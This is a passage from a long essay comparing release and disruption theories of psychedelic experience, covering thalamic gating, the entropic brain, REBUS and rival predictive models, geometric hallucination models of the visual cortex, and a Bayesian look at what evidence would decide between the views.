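*Fearful symmetry in altered states* (Goldreich, 2025), a paper on psychoanalysis and psychedelics, describes a clinical version of the hidden form. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Guss proposes that the self consists of several "self-states", some of them cut off from the others, and that psychedelics let them communicate and become conscious together. People may then recognise a part of themselves that seems familiar but long forgotten. This resembles Myers's subliminal self, except that it is entirely inside the brain. The sense of familiarity does not show that the forgotten part was conscious in the meantime.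 A tune remembered after twenty years is also familiar, but few people would say they had been hearing it all that time.

Defenders of hidden experience have to show that people can have experiences they are unable to report, a possibility philosophers debate as "overflow". Latent capacities are much easier to believe in, perhaps too easy, since a brain can produce a migraine aura or an epileptic seizure, and in that sense both are latent in everybody. The latent-capacity version is worth stating only if a particular inhibitor is holding back a particular, ready-made process. James's crossbow is a good model because the bow is already drawn.

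### A gate in the thalamus

One candidate for the inhibitor controls which sensory signals reach the cortex. In 2001 the psychiatrist Franz Vollenweider and the neuroscientist Mark Geyer proposed a model built around the thalamus, which relays signals from every sense except smell to the cortex. Two structures deep in the brain, the striatum and the pallidum, inhibit the thalamus and so limit what it passes on. The cortex excites the striatum, forming a loop through which it helps regulate its own input. Brainstem cells supply serotonin to several parts of this loop. Vollenweider and Geyer argued that if a drug such as psilocybin overstimulates the serotonin receptors there, the inhibition weakens and the thalamus lets through more signals, which flood the cortex.

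van Elk and Yaden (2022), in *Pharmacological, neural, and psychological mechanisms underlying psychedelics*, include weaker filtering by the thalamus among the effects that researchers have associated with these drugs. They also report that 5-HT2A receptors occur in the thalamus and in the reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory cells around it, as well as in the cortex. A psychedelic could therefore act on the gate directly. The location of the receptors doesn't settle which way the gate moves, however, because exciting the inhibitory cells of the reticular nucleus could close it further.

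The model suits the milder effects best. Stronger colours, richer sounds and a feeling of being overwhelmed are roughly what one would expect if the cortex received more sensory input than usual. A landscape that appears behind closed eyes in a quiet room is harder to explain, since there is little sensory input to let through. Vollenweider and Geyer held that the thalamus also regulates information from inside the brain, and the model can explain such visions only if they are right.

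If the model is right, it supports latent capacity more than hidden experience. On most theories of consciousness, a signal that stops at the thalamus never becomes part of what a person experiences, so letting it through produces a new experience. The extra input might even give people more information about the world, which they could use in experiments on sensory gating, the brain's damping of repeated or irrelevant input. But Vollenweider and Geyer were trying to explain psychosis, and in their account people become confused because the cortex fails to integrate the flood of input. A supporter of the disruption view can therefore accept the whole model and describe the trip as the experience of having an overloaded cortex.

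### The entropic brain

Another tradition holds that the brain restricts its own activity. Freud distinguished the "primary process", which is loose, emotional and dreamlike thinking, from the orderly "secondary process" that the ego imposes on it as a person grows up. In 1963 the psychiatrist Gerald Klee applied this distinction to LSD. He suggested that the drug breaks down barriers that limit the spread of excitation between brain areas, without necessarily raising total excitation. He admitted that he had no adequate physiological evidence.

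In 2014, Carhart-Harris and colleagues gave the idea a quantitative form, the entropic brain hypothesis. Entropy here is a measure of uncertainty. If a brain has only four patterns of activity and spends 85% of its time in one and 5% in each of the others, an observer who guesses the common pattern will usually be right. Multiplying each pattern's share of the time by the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share, and adding the results, gives an entropy of about 0.85 bits. If the brain spends 25% of its time in each pattern, the entropy is 2 bits, and any guess has a one in four chance of being right.

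According to the hypothesis, the quality of a conscious state depends on how high this uncertainty is. Normal adult brains are slightly more orderly than the balance point between order and disorder, and psychedelics move them closer to it. The hypothesis attributes this order to the default mode network, a group of connected regions that is most active when people are not occupied with a task. Carhart-Harris and colleagues identify this network with Freud's ego. Normally, when it is active, the networks that deal with outside tasks are quiet, and vice versa. A psychedelic loosens the connections within the default mode network, and networks that usually take turns can be active together. Regions that the default mode network had kept in check, especially in the inner temporal lobes, which are important for memory, then become freer to act on their own.

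As Swanson describes the theory of Carhart-Harris and colleagues, suppressing entropy helps people to be realistic, plan ahead and see through wishful or paranoid fantasies, but it also has "a limiting or narrowing influence on consciousness". Carhart-Harris and colleagues suggested that in mild depression the network suppresses entropy too strongly, with more careful self-examination and less flexible thinking. They also described the psychedelic state as a "regressive" style of thought that resembles dreaming sleep and early psychosis in some ways. The word "regressive" fits Jackson's principle, though it is an odd one for an expansion of consciousness.

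In the example of the four patterns, entropy more than doubled without any new pattern appearing, because the brain divided its time more evenly among the four. That is a kind of release, since the dominant pattern had been crowding out the others. But entropy would also rise if the brain produced random noise, so the theory does not settle the matter in favour of release. Researchers still have to ask whether the drugged brain enters more meaningful states or only noisier ones.

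Another reason for caution comes from integrated information theory, a leading theory of consciousness. Swanson describes how Andrew Gallimore, who has since helped to plan the DMT colour test, restated the hypothesis in that theory's terms. In the theory, a mechanism in the brain carries information to the extent that its present state limits what could have come before and what could come next. For example, if the default mode network is active, the task networks are probably not. When a psychedelic removes such limits, the brain becomes more flexible, but each mechanism carries less of this information. Gallimore also acknowledged that his model works out the consequences of higher entropy but does not explain how the drugs raise it.

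### Relaxed expectations

In 2019, Carhart-Harris and Friston tried to explain how psychedelics might release experiences that the brain holds back. Their model, REBUS ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"), combines the entropic brain hypothesis with the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input.

In this theory, the brain has many levels. Low levels deal with things like edges, tones and bodily feelings, and higher ones with objects and situations. At the top are very general expectations, including a person's idea of who they are. Each level sends predictions to the one below, and a prediction that fits cancels the incoming signal. Only the mismatch, called the "prediction error", travels upward. A firmly held expectation at the top can therefore suppress much of the activity lower down.

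How firmly the brain holds an expectation is a matter of precision, which is one divided by the variance. An expectation held before the evidence arrives is a prior. In the simplest case, the brain combines a prior with a signal by taking a weighted average:

estimate = (prior precision × prior + signal precision × signal) ÷ (prior precision + signal precision)

Suppose somebody is looking at a wall. She expects the wall to be still, so the prior for its movement is 0, with a precision of 4. Small eye movements and noise in her visual system produce a movement signal of 10, with a precision of 1. The estimate is (4 × 0 + 1 × 10) ÷ 5 = 2, and the wall looks almost still. If a psychedelic lowers the precision of the prior to 1, the estimate becomes (1 × 0 + 1 × 10) ÷ 2 = 5, and the wall appears to drift.

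The woman's estimate changed from a wall that was almost still to one that is drifting. The signal was 10 in both cases, so the change can naturally be described as the drug releasing movement that the prior had been holding back. She still has only one estimate, however, because relaxing a prior changes which estimate the brain forms and does not by itself add experience.

A defender of REBUS can reply that experience becomes more varied over time, and the arithmetic supports this. If the signals over the next few seconds are -10, 0 and 10, the estimates are -2, 0 and 2 with the strong prior, and -5, 0 and 5 with the relaxed prior. The range grows from 4 to 10, and this greater diversity is half of what Carhart-Harris and Friston mean by the "richness" of experience. However, there is still only one estimate at each moment.

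The new estimate doesn't have to be more accurate either. The wall is still, so 5 is a bigger mistake than 2. But 5 would have been the better answer if she had been looking at the side of a lorry pulling away at a speed of 10. Relaxing a prior improves perception when the prior was wrong or the brain was too sure of it. Carhart-Harris and Friston apply this idea to therapy. A depressed man may be so sure he is worthless that he can't take in evidence to the contrary, and a few hours with a weaker prior might let him change his mind.

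REBUS also implies that people should feel less certain on psychedelics. In this calculation, the precision of the estimate is the sum of the two precisions, so it falls from 5 to 2. If the drug had instead left the prior's precision at 4 and raised the signal's precision from 1 to 4, the estimate would again be 5, from (4 × 0 + 4 × 10) ÷ 8, but its precision would be 8. The wall would appear to drift just as much, but the woman would be much surer of it. People on psychedelics sometimes feel that they no longer know anything for certain, as REBUS implies, but they also come back with revelations that they cannot doubt. Osmond wrote that "those who have had these experiences know."

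According to Carhart-Harris and Friston, most of what gets through comes from inside the brain, particularly from the limbic system, a set of regions important for emotion and memory. They allow that the outside world may have more influence at lower doses. Their theory is thus mainly about the release of feelings and memories, whereas Huxley hoped that psychedelics would let in more of reality. Swanson suggests a way to connect the two ideas. Expectations also guide what people look at and touch, as when someone crossing a dark room reaches for the table they expect to find. With weaker expectations, people might examine things they normally ignore, such as the folds of a curtain. They would learn something real about the curtain but miss other things while they studied it.

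REBUS does not settle whether the released material was hidden experience or a latent capacity. Carhart-Harris and Friston compare the higher levels to a summary that makes the content of the lower levels disappear, or at least go unheard. Content that disappears is not experienced and is only latent, but content that goes unheard might be hidden experience. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, because a weight of 1 against 4 determines how much a signal affects the estimate, not whether anyone experiences it.

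### Do babies experience more?

If the filter consists of expectations, people must learn much of it, and a baby should have less of it. Huxley drew this conclusion, and Swanson quotes his view that before the valve has fully developed a child can live "in a kind of visionary world". Osmond hoped that psychedelics would let people drop their learned assumptions for a while and see "with an innocent eye". He supported this with the perceptual demonstrations of Adelbert Ames, who built rooms and objects that people misperceive because they assume, for instance, that a room has square corners. Some psychoanalysts whom Goldreich discusses also think that psedychelics return people to an early openness, before they built up their defences. They think this can bring back an infant's helplessness as well as its feelings of boundless unity.

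The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik made the best-known modern case for wide infant awareness in *The Philosophical Baby* (2009). She compares adult attention to a spotlight, which lights one thing, and a baby's to a lantern, which lights everything around it. Babies are easily distracted and notice things that are irrelevant to an adult's task. Gopnik has also compared their state to that of an adult on a psychedelic. Combined with REBUS, her account gives an argument for release, in which growing up narrows awareness and psychedelics restore some of its original width by weakening what narrowed it.

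The narrowing does occur in at least some cases. Babies of about six months can tell apart speech sounds that do not occur in their parents' language, and by their first birthday they have lost much of this ability. Japanese babies hear the difference between "r" and "l" better than most Japanese adults do.

But a baby can be less selective than an adult without being aware of more. A baby who cannot ignore a slamming door may stop being aware of the toy in its hand, so that its attention jumps from one thing to another instead of taking in everything at once. A lack of selection might also make experience blurry, and newborns do see fine detail far less well than adults. Babies cannot describe what they experience, so researchers observe where they look and for how long. These observations can show how distractible babies are, but the claim that their awareness spreads widely, like the light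 of a lantern, is an interpretation.

Even if babies do experience more, an adult on LSD may not be recovering a baby's experience. Many of the things people see on psychedelics, such as cities and temples, require an adult's knowledge of the world. In REBUS terms, the drug relaxes a prior without removing it, whereas a baby has not yet formed that prior. Some infant abilities may also be lost for good, because learning reshapes the brain as well as inhibiting parts of it. Speech sounds would be a good way to test this. If the adult brain is only suppressing the old distinction, a Japanese adult who confuses "r" and "l" might hear the difference during a trip, but a psychedelic could not release it if the circuits have changed.

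### Priors that grow stronger

Some rival predictive accounts reverse the central claim of REBUS, that psychedelics weaken the influence of the brain's predictions. In 2009 the psychiatric researchers Philip Corlett, Chris Frith and Paul Fletcher suggested that LSD makes sensory signals noisy while predictions stay normal or become stronger. When the first modern brain scans on psilocybin appeared, Suresh Muthukumaraswamy and colleagues, including Carhart-Harris, gave a different reason to think predictions gain influence. Psychedelics excite large cells deep in the cortex that are thought to carry predictions. If these cells become too excitable, the brain's models of the world might intrude into awareness without prompting from the senses. Carhart-Harris has therefore changed his position on whether psychedelics strengthen or weaken predictions.

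The weighted average also covers cases where expectation outweighs the senses. Let 0 stand for plain wallpaper and 10 for a face. Normally the signal from the wallpaper, at 0, has a precision of 4, and a vague expectation of faces, at 10, has a precision of 1. The estimate is 2, and the person sees wallpaper. If the drug swaps the precisions, the estimate is 8, and the person sees a face. There was no face, so no signal from one was being suppressed. The brain's guess has overruled good evidence, which sounds much more like disruption. A defender of latent capacity could still say that the drug has freed the brain's ability to imagine faces from a restraint that good evidence normally provides.

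Sarit Pink-Hashkes and colleagues proposed in 2017 that psychedelics break up broad predictions into many that are too specific. The prediction "a tree", for example, might become separate predictions about this leaf and that patch of bark. Each of these fits less of the input, so errors multiply, and the brain's attempts to compensate produce many of the effects. Swanson reviewed these models in 2018 and found they shared little beyond the idea that psychedelics interfere with the priors that normally constrain the brain.

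Adam Safron and colleagues (2025) accept that priors can relax, but think this happens mainly when the drug stimulates the 5-HT2A receptor very strongly. Under weaker stimulation, they expect priors to strengthen, depending on the brain system and the circumstances. They call the combined model ALBUS, "altered beliefs under psychedelics". It offers an explanation for effects that REBUS has trouble explaining, such as seeing faces in clouds, paranoid certainty, and the conviction that everything is full of meaning. But if priors can strengthen or relax depending on dose, circumstances and brain region, the model can fit almost any trip. To make ALBUS testable, its supporters have to predict which priors will strengthen at which dose.

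Colin Bredenberg and colleagues were more specific in a 2024 computer model. They trained artificial neural networks in two alternating phases, a "wake" phase in which the networks processed input and a "sleep" phase in which they generated activity from the top down. To imitate a psychedelic, the researchers moved a waking network part of the way towards sleep. Its activity became more variable, and it began to show hallucination-like patterns. If psychedelics work this way, they would release a latent capacity, since everyone's brain produces dreams. They would not let in more of the world, because the senses would have less influence as dreamlike activity increased. The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce such effects, but not that the drugs use it.

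The anatomical evidence for REBUS is also disputed. Carhart-Harris and Friston argued that psychedelics act mainly at the top of the hierarchy, partly because 5-HT2A receptors are densest in high-level regions of the cortex. But van Elk and Yaden point out that researchers who mapped the receptor with another method found the highest concentration in the visual cortex, much nearer the bottom. Psychedelics might then alter vision directly, and the resulting strange input could partly explain why high-level beliefs loosen. This matters for the release view because a disturbance that begins in the visual cortex need not involve lifting any restriction from above.

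Other critics accept that psychedelics loosen beliefs but question what follows from it. Hugh McGovern and colleagues argued in 2024 that psychedelics can increase both the number of insights people have and how convincing they feel, and that some of these insights will be false. In *These aren't the beliefs you're looking for* (2026), the philosopher Celia Blaise argues that loosening people's beliefs or widening their awareness could just as easily worsen their distress as relieve it. Theories of this kind therefore can't explain why most patients in the published trials improve, she argues, unless they add that the experience usually feels good. A small study of smokers who took psilocybin, which had no control group, fits her argument fairly well. Those who quit had reported stronger mystical experiences, which typically include intense positive emotion, but the drug had not felt more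 intense to them overall. If the brain does hold experiences back, some of them may be false or frightening, and a person may be better off without them.

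## The view that the experience is a product of disrupted function

The disruption view holds that the drug impairs the brain and uncovers nothing. It goes back to psychiatrists who took drugs hoping to experience temporary madness.

### Model psychoses

In the late nineteenth century Emil Kraepelin, a founder of modern psychiatry, gave drugs to himself and his students in the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory. According to Swanson, he and his followers wanted psychiatrists to experience something like a psychosis so that they would understand what their patients described, and to watch the symptoms appear and fade in healthy volunteers. Knauer and Maloney, two of Kraepelin's pupils, wrote in 1913 of giving one another "such substances as will produce in us transitory psychoses". Tea, alcohol, morphine and bromide had been disappointing because the states they caused had little in common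 with real insanity, but Knauer and Maloney thought mescaline's effects were closer to it.

Demand for a drug that mimicked psychosis eventually encouraged the Swiss company Sandoz to market LSD in the 1940s. The drug's effects suggested that psychotic patients' bodies might produce a similar poison, or that one of their natural brain chemicals might be out of balance. Serotonin became a candidate for that chemical when researchers found that LSD can block it. In 1955 a neuropharmacology conference named the whole class of drugs "psychotomimetic".

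Swanson distinguishes mimicking something from modelling it. A bullsnake can sound like a rattlesnake by rattling its tail against dry leaves, but it has no venom, so studying it would not show how venom works. If LSD only mimics psychosis, studying a trip may teach psychiatrists just as little about the illness. To know whether it did more, they needed to understand both the drug and the illness, and they understood neither. They risked circular reasoning, explaining psychosis by what the drugs did and the drugs by what they supposed went wrong in psychosis.

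Osmond had worked on model psychoses, but by 1957 he wanted to drop the word "psychotomimetic". The drugs were helping some psychiatric patients, which was hard to explain if their main effect was to cause mental illness. He accepted that the drugs could imitate mental illness, "but they do much more".

This was a good reason to change the name but a poor one to reject the disruption view, because a trip could result from impaired processing without resembling schizophrenia. A migraine aura, for example, comes from a disturbance in the cortex and doesn't resemble any mental illness. The benefits don't rule out disruption either. Electroconvulsive therapy relieves severe depression by causing a seizure, and few people would say that the seizure uncovers a part of the mind.

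### Noise that the brain takes seriously

Modern defenders of the view start from the 5-HT2A receptor and rarely mention psychosis. They argue that activating the receptor destabilises circuits in the cortex, which then interpret their own unstable activity imperfectly.

The philosophers Brogaard and Gatzia (2024), in *Psychedelics*, give a detailed version of this view for psilocybin. The drug acts on large cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. This raises the level of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical, and makes nearby cells too excitable. Colours may look phosphorescent because V1 responds to them too strongly. The extra glutamate also stimulates inhibitory cells that act on the thalamus, which then removes less of the random and irrelevant activity from the signals it passes on. The visual system therefore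 interprets a noisy signal as if it were precise.

In the earlier example of the drifting wall, the drug does not change the woman's expectation that the wall is still, but it gives too much weight to the noise that contradicts it. She sees the wall drift and is also surer that it is drifting. She judges the wall less accurately than before, and her expectation had not been hiding any real movement. Brogaard and Gatzia do not think that predictive theories can explain psychedelic experience as a whole, and they propose a different theory of perception.

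Brogaard and Gatzia's account of thinking is closer to the release view. In the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and reasoning, they expect over-excited cells and a flood of input to weaken the usual constraints on thought, so that people make more distant associations. Given the word "husband", for example, most people think of "wife", and a more distant response would be "stupid". They call this a "temporary lifting of the normal constraints on thinking", a description that also fits Carhart-Harris's view. Disruption is easier to tell from release in vision, where we can ask exactly what the drug is supposed to have uncovered.

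### Why people see tunnels and spirals

In the late 1950s Hofmann ate 32 dried Mexican mushrooms. At the peak he saw abstract motifs that changed shape and colour so fast that he feared being "torn into this whirlpool of form and color". Heinrich Klüver, who studied mescaline visions in the 1920s, had found that most simple patterns of this kind belong to four groups, which he called form constants: tunnels and funnels, spirals, lattices such as honeycombs, and cobwebs.

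Drugs are not the only cause. Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *What Geometric Visual Hallucinations Tell Us about the Visual Cortex*, list flickering light, falling asleep, waking up, sensory deprivation and firm pressure on the eyeballs. They note that people usually see the patterns with both eyes and that the patterns move when the eyes move, and they conclude that the patterns arise in the brain. There is more direct evidence in a 1963 experiment cited by Ermentrout and Cowan (1979), in *A Mathematical Theory of Visual Hallucination Patterns*. LSD caused visual hallucinations in 13 of 16 blind people, some of whom had no eyes at all. (All 16 already had spontaneous visual experiences, so they may not be typical of blind people.)

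Ermentrout and Cowan's explanation depends on how the visual field is laid out on V1. Suppose we describe a point in the visual field by its distance r from the centre of gaze and its direction θ around that centre, like an hour on a clock face. The retina packs its output cells most densely at the centre, and V1 gives every one of them about the same amount of room. The centre therefore takes up far more cortex than the edges. By the figures that Bressloff and colleagues use, one degree of the visual field covers 11.5 mm of V1 at the centre of gaze, and only half as much 1.7 degrees away from it. Farther out, the position (x, y) on a flattened V1 is close to

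x = a × ln r, y = b × θ

where a and b are constants. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the distance from the centre is about the same step across the cortex. Going from 5 to 10 degrees takes roughly as many millimetres as going from 10 to 20.

A circle around the centre of gaze has one value of r and every value of θ, so it becomes a straight line in the y direction on the cortex. A ray pointing outwards has one value of θ, so it becomes a straight line in the x direction. A spiral whose angle increases steadily with the logarithm of r becomes a slanting line.

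The map also works in reverse. If parallel stripes of active cells appear on V1, the person should see rings that crowd together towards the centre, like the inside of a tunnel, or rays streaming outwards, or a spiral, depending on the angle of the stripes.

Ermentrout and Cowan argued that the stripes appear because the resting state of V1 becomes unstable. Their model cortex contains excitatory and inhibitory cells, and on balance cells excite their close neighbours and suppress cells a little farther away. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing had shown that such interactions can turn a uniform state into a regular pattern. His work concerned chemicals, and Quanta Magazine's *A Math Theory for Why People Hallucinate* (2018) notes that he never applied the idea to a real biological problem.

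The activity in V1 is never perfectly even. We can treat any unevenness as a mixture of waves with different spacings, and in a simplified version of the model each wave grows or dies according to

growth rate = excitability × amplification − decay

Suppose the decay is 1. The amplification depends on the spacing of the wave. If the activity of the whole area rises at once, excitation and inhibition cancel, so the amplification is 0. A very fine ripple averages out within the reach of each cell's connections, so its amplification is only about 0.02. At an intermediate spacing, each peak excites itself while most of its inhibition falls on the troughs, and the amplification might be 0.47.

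With an excitability of 2, even this best-placed wave has a growth rate of 2 × 0.47 − 1 = −0.06, so all the waves die out and V1 stays uniform. With an excitability of 2.5, its growth rate is about 0.18, and it grows until the cells can't fire any faster. The very fine ripple and the uniform rise still die out. This modest increase in excitability produces stripes, and the wiring determines their spacing. If waves in several directions grow together, they form hexagons and other lattices.

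Bressloff and colleagues added the fact that V1 cells respond best to edges at particular angles and connect over longer distances mainly with cells that prefer similar angles. Their model can also produce patterns of short line segments that look like honeycombs and cobwebs. They calculate that the 30 to 36 stripes people typically see correspond to a pattern that repeats every 2.4 to 3.2 mm on the cortex. This is about twice the measured spacing of V1's repeating units, each of which handles every edge angle for one small part of the visual field. This relationship suggests that the pattern arises in V1.

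### What the model leaves out

The evidence for this account is a match between shapes and spacings, not a recording of stripes in the visual cortex of somebody on LSD. Explanations of the drug's role have also been vague. Ermentrout and Cowan thought that LSD might quieten brainstem cells that normally inhibit the cortex, but they cited experiments in which blocking those cells was not enough to cause hallucinations, and they simply assumed that something else also contributed. Bressloff and colleagues still pointed to the brainstem in 2002. The 5-HT2A receptors in V1 would be a more direct cause, but the model works with either explanation because it requires only that excitability rises.

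Ermentrout and Cowan also looked only for stationary patterns, whereas the lattices people see on psychedelics often flow. The usual calculation assumes that V1 receives no input from the eyes, but *Reproducibility via neural fields of visual illusions induced by localized stimuli* (2024) objects that V1 normally depends on input from the retina. The model is therefore better suited to patterns seen with the eyes closed than to a carpet that seems to move in daylight.

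Flickering light is useful here because it makes people see geometric patterns without a drug. *A Model for the Origin and Properties of Flicker-Induced Geometric Phosphenes* lists spirals, targets, rays, honeycombs and checkerboards among these patterns, with spirals common at about 15 flashes a second. The cortical model is a leading explanation of these patterns too, but according to the review *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations*, the mechanism is still debated, and loops between the thalamus and the cortex may also contribute.

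If the model is broadly right, the golden lattice of an LSD trip is a new pattern. A thin layer of oil heated evenly from below forms regular rolls or hexagons once the heating passes a certain point, but the cold oil was not suppressing them. Similarly, on this model, V1 has no separate lattice circuit that is normally suppressed. The lattice forms in the same cells that normally respond to the wall.

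In Ermentrout and Cowan's model, the instability comes partly from a loss of inhibition, which a defender of latent capacity can cite as support. V1 also has a permanent tendency to form lattices. But the release view requires a ready-made process that an inhibitor holds back, like the infant toe reflex, and the model has no such process.

### Higher in some ways, lower in others

Many users say psychedelics took them to a "higher" state of consciousness, which seems an unlikely result of impaired processing. The word "higher" implies a single scale, and researchers often do rank states on one, with coma at the bottom, sedation above it and ordinary wakefulness at the top. *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity* reports that LSD, psilocybin and ketamine raise one proposed index of conscious level above its value in wakeful rest, and concludes that the scale "extends in both directions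 from the baseline state".

Bayne and Carter reject the scale because, in their view, consciousness varies along several dimensions, and a state would count as higher than ordinary wakefulness only if it were higher on all of them. The laboratory findings they reviewed include the enhanced perception and impaired thinking mentioned earlier, but also experiences of unity, which fit neither description. In *Altered consciousness isn’t higher consciousness*, Farrow (2018) illustrates the contrast between perception and thinking with Bayne's example that psychedelics increase the "bandwidth" of perception but make people worse at understanding proverbs.

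Bayne argues that some changes in the psychedelic state are neither gains nor losses. It makes no sense to ask whether a feeling of oneness, or a diluted sense of time, is higher or lower than its absence. He is replying to the suggestion that someone could keep the scale by letting the gains and losses cancel, which would put the psychedelic state near the middle.

The published commentary by Fortier-Davy and Millière accepts the conclusion but finds a problem in the reasoning. If we can compare the dimensions with one another, a large gain on one could outweigh a small loss on another, just as a person who becomes much happier but finds slightly less meaning in life is still better off overall. A mixture of gains and losses would then not show that the psychedelic state is no higher. If we can't compare them, even a state that scored higher on every dimension would not be higher overall,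 so the laboratory findings are irrelevant. They note that Bayne also argues on conceptual grounds, without relying on laboratory findings, that being conscious doesn't come in degrees, just as a dog that is furrier and faster than another is not more of a dog.

Fortier-Davy and Millière also doubt that there is one psychedelic state to assess. After a high dose of DMT, strong bodily sensations can abruptly give way to no sensation of the body, so the same person would score above normal for bodily awareness at one moment and far below it shortly afterwards. They suggest adding dimensions, such as how real an experience seems, but ask what would determine the right number.

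Bayne and Carter's article annoyed people. In an interview in *The Dimensions of Consciousness* (Carter and Preller, 2020), Carter says that some readers took her to mean that psychedelics cause a lower state, when she meant that "higher or lower" is the wrong question. She also doubts that any state could be higher on every dimension. People turn down the music when they need to concentrate, so a richer flow of sensation may reduce their ability to use it.

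This trade-off fits the disruption view and the filter hypothesis equally well. Bergson and Huxley thought that the brain narrows experience because a narrow experience is more useful, so they would have expected people with an open filter to understand proverbs badly. The review *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* describes an earlier proposal that separates the range of things a person can experience from how far the person can use them in thought and action. A drug could widen that range while reducing that use, either by opening a filter or by causing a fault. Bayne and Carter's argument therefore does not show that psychedelics merely disrupt the brain. It does show that the feeling of having reached a higher state is not enough to conclude that there is a higher state for the drug to release.

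### Trips that make sense

One difficulty for this view is that many trips do not feel like a malfunction. People report long, coherent scenes and insights into their own lives, and they may value these for years. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Devon Stoliker asks, if psilocybin makes the brain more disorganised, "why do some people have highly meaningful and coherent experiences?"

Suppose a woman on psilocybin closes her eyes and finds herself in a house where every room contains somebody she has quarrelled with. Unstable activity in her visual cortex couldn't produce that story by itself. But her visual system has spent decades turning patchy signals into faces and rooms, and she remembers the quarrels. On the disruption view, the drug disturbs her brain activity, and her stored knowledge shapes the result into a coherent scene.

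Ermentrout and Cowan cite a 1963 report by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Phanor Perot that electrical stimulation of the temporal cortex made patients hear, feel and see things that were not there. The current that triggered these experiences contained no scene, so the patients' brains must have supplied the content.

The reply also explains why trips have both shared and personal elements. Ermentrout and Cowan note that the simple geometric forms of the early stages do not seem to depend on a person's past, whereas complex imagery comes later. We would expect this if the forms reflect wiring that everybody has and the complex imagery draws on what each person has learned.

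A defender of the release view can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the drug released the quarrels, since they were already in her memory. That follows only if something had been holding them back. The woman could have thought of those people while sober, and recalling them in an unusual way does not show that anything had been suppressing them. The case for release would be stronger if she had recovered a memory that she had repeatedly failed to reach, and later confirmed it. Stored knowledge can therefore explain how disruption produces order, but this does not rule out that some of the order comes from release.

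The lasting benefits of trips are weaker evidence against disruption than they seem. Swanson cites studies in which a single session raised people's optimism for at least two weeks or made them more open to new experience over the longer term, and others in which patients whose ego dissolved completely were more likely to improve. But people also change their lives after a car crash, so the fact that an event did somebody good doesn't show how it came about. The feeling of profundity could itself be an effect of the drug. A supporter of disruption can also accept that people learn from trips. Someone whose sense of self vanishes while experience continues has good reason to think that experience can occur without a sense of self, even if a fault in the brain caused the episode.

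### Which function, and disrupted how?

Stoliker and his colleagues gave psilocybin to 62 healthy adults who had never taken a psychedelic and scanned them while they rested, meditated, listened to music or watched a film. They found what Stoliker calls a "hidden order" in the brain activity of the people whose experience had changed most. Disruption can produce order. In Ermentrout and Cowan's model, it replaces the resting state with more orderly stripes. The finding would be surprising if "disruption" meant that the drug adds random noise, because the strongest trips should then have gone with the most disordered brain activity. The disruption view could therefore be compatible with either more order or less.

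The account of the thalamus has the same problem. In Vollenweider and Geyer's model, the drug weakens the inhibition of the thalamus, which lets too much through. In Brogaard and Gatzia's account, the drug increases inhibition in the thalamus, and the cortex still receives too much. They cite reduced blood flow there as support. If either more or less inhibition can have this effect, a scan of the thalamus could be evidence against one of the two versions but not against the general idea.

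A change is a disruption only if something works worse than it did before, and to judge that we need to know what it was supposed to do. Fortier-Davy and Millière make this point about the word "impairment", which has a clear meaning for tasks with a normal level of performance, such as remembering a list of words. Having a boundary between oneself and the room may not be such a task, so anyone who calls its loss an impairment has to say what the boundary enabled the person to do and show that they can no longer do it.

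The cortical model of geometric patterns makes predictions precise enough to test. With the figures that Bressloff and colleagues use, a honeycomb that repeats every 2.8 mm on V1 should have cells about 0.24 degrees wide at the centre of gaze, 1.7 degrees wide at a distance of 10 degrees, and 3.1 degrees wide at 20. If people on LSD reliably drew honeycombs with cells of the same size all the way out, that would be strong evidence against the model. A similar theory of ego dissolution or of the beings people meet on DMT would need to identify a brain process and predict which experiences follow when it fails. No disruption account of either is yet as precise as the one for honeycombs.

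## What each view predicts

Supporters of the release and disruption views sometimes describe the same event in nearly the same words. *Uncovering Psychedelics* describes REBUS, a release theory, as proposing that the drugs disrupt the brain's hierarchy by reducing the constraints that higher levels place on lower ones. *Bridging the Gap?* applies the thalamic filter model to both psychosis and psychedelic states. Even Huxley thought mescaline inhibits ordinary brain activity.

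Both sides agree that psychedelics disturb the brain. Removing an inhibition is itself a disruption, so evidence that the drugs disturb the brain can't decide between the views. They disagree about whether the disturbance uncovers something the sober brain had or could have had, or whether it only adds error.

### How much a result should count

A result helps to decide between two views only if one of them made it more likely than the other did. The rule is the one that applied to the failed search for telepathy:

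odds after = odds before × (probability of the result on one view ÷ probability of the result on the other)

This is a form of Bayes's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the approach to rational degrees of belief based on this theorem.

The figures in these examples are illustrative. If someone thinks release and disruption are equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose a scan then shows more varied brain activity on LSD, a result with a probability of 0.6 under release and 0.5 under disruption. The odds become 1.2 to 1, and belief in release rises from 50% to about 55%. If volunteers on LSD instead improve at a particular task, and this result has a probability of 0.5 under release but only 0.05 under disruption, belief in release rises from 50% to about 91%. The improvement is less likely under release than the varied scan is, but it is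 much stronger evidence for release because it is so unlikely under disruption.

Weak results can add up if they are independent. Four that each multiply the odds by 1.2 would together raise confidence in a view from 50% to about 67%. Four analyses of the same volunteers' scans are not independent, and Yaden and colleagues warn that many of the speculations about brain entropy go back to two small studies.

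The rule also penalizes vague predictions. Suppose one theory gives a rise in brain activity, a fall and no change a probability of about 0.33 each, while its rival gives a fall a probability of 0.9. If activity falls, belief in the rival goes from 50% to about 73%. If activity does not fall, belief in the rival drops to about 13%. The vague theory can therefore gain a lot of support, but only when its rival has made a bold prediction that fails.

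Keith Augustine, who co-wrote a chapter against life after death with Yonatan Fishman, applies the same reasoning to the broader group of views that includes the transmission view. Secular Frontier's *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10* reports that he imagines two office trays, one labelled "minds require brains to exist" and the other labelled with the opposite claim. The reader sorts slips of paper, each stating a fact, into the tray whose claim makes that fact more likely. A slip might state, for example, that minds degenerate in old age when brains do. The parapsychologist John Palmer objects that both claims predict such facts. Augustine replies that supporters can make any theory fit if they keep adding untestable assumptions.

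Augustine is right that the bare claim that minds don't require brains gives no reason to expect dementia. James's version does give a reason, since a damaged channel would transmit badly, so dementia does not count against it. But his version is only one of many ways in which a mind might not require a brain. Someone who finds the general idea plausible has to divide their belief among all of them, so James's version starts with lower odds.

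### What added noise cannot do

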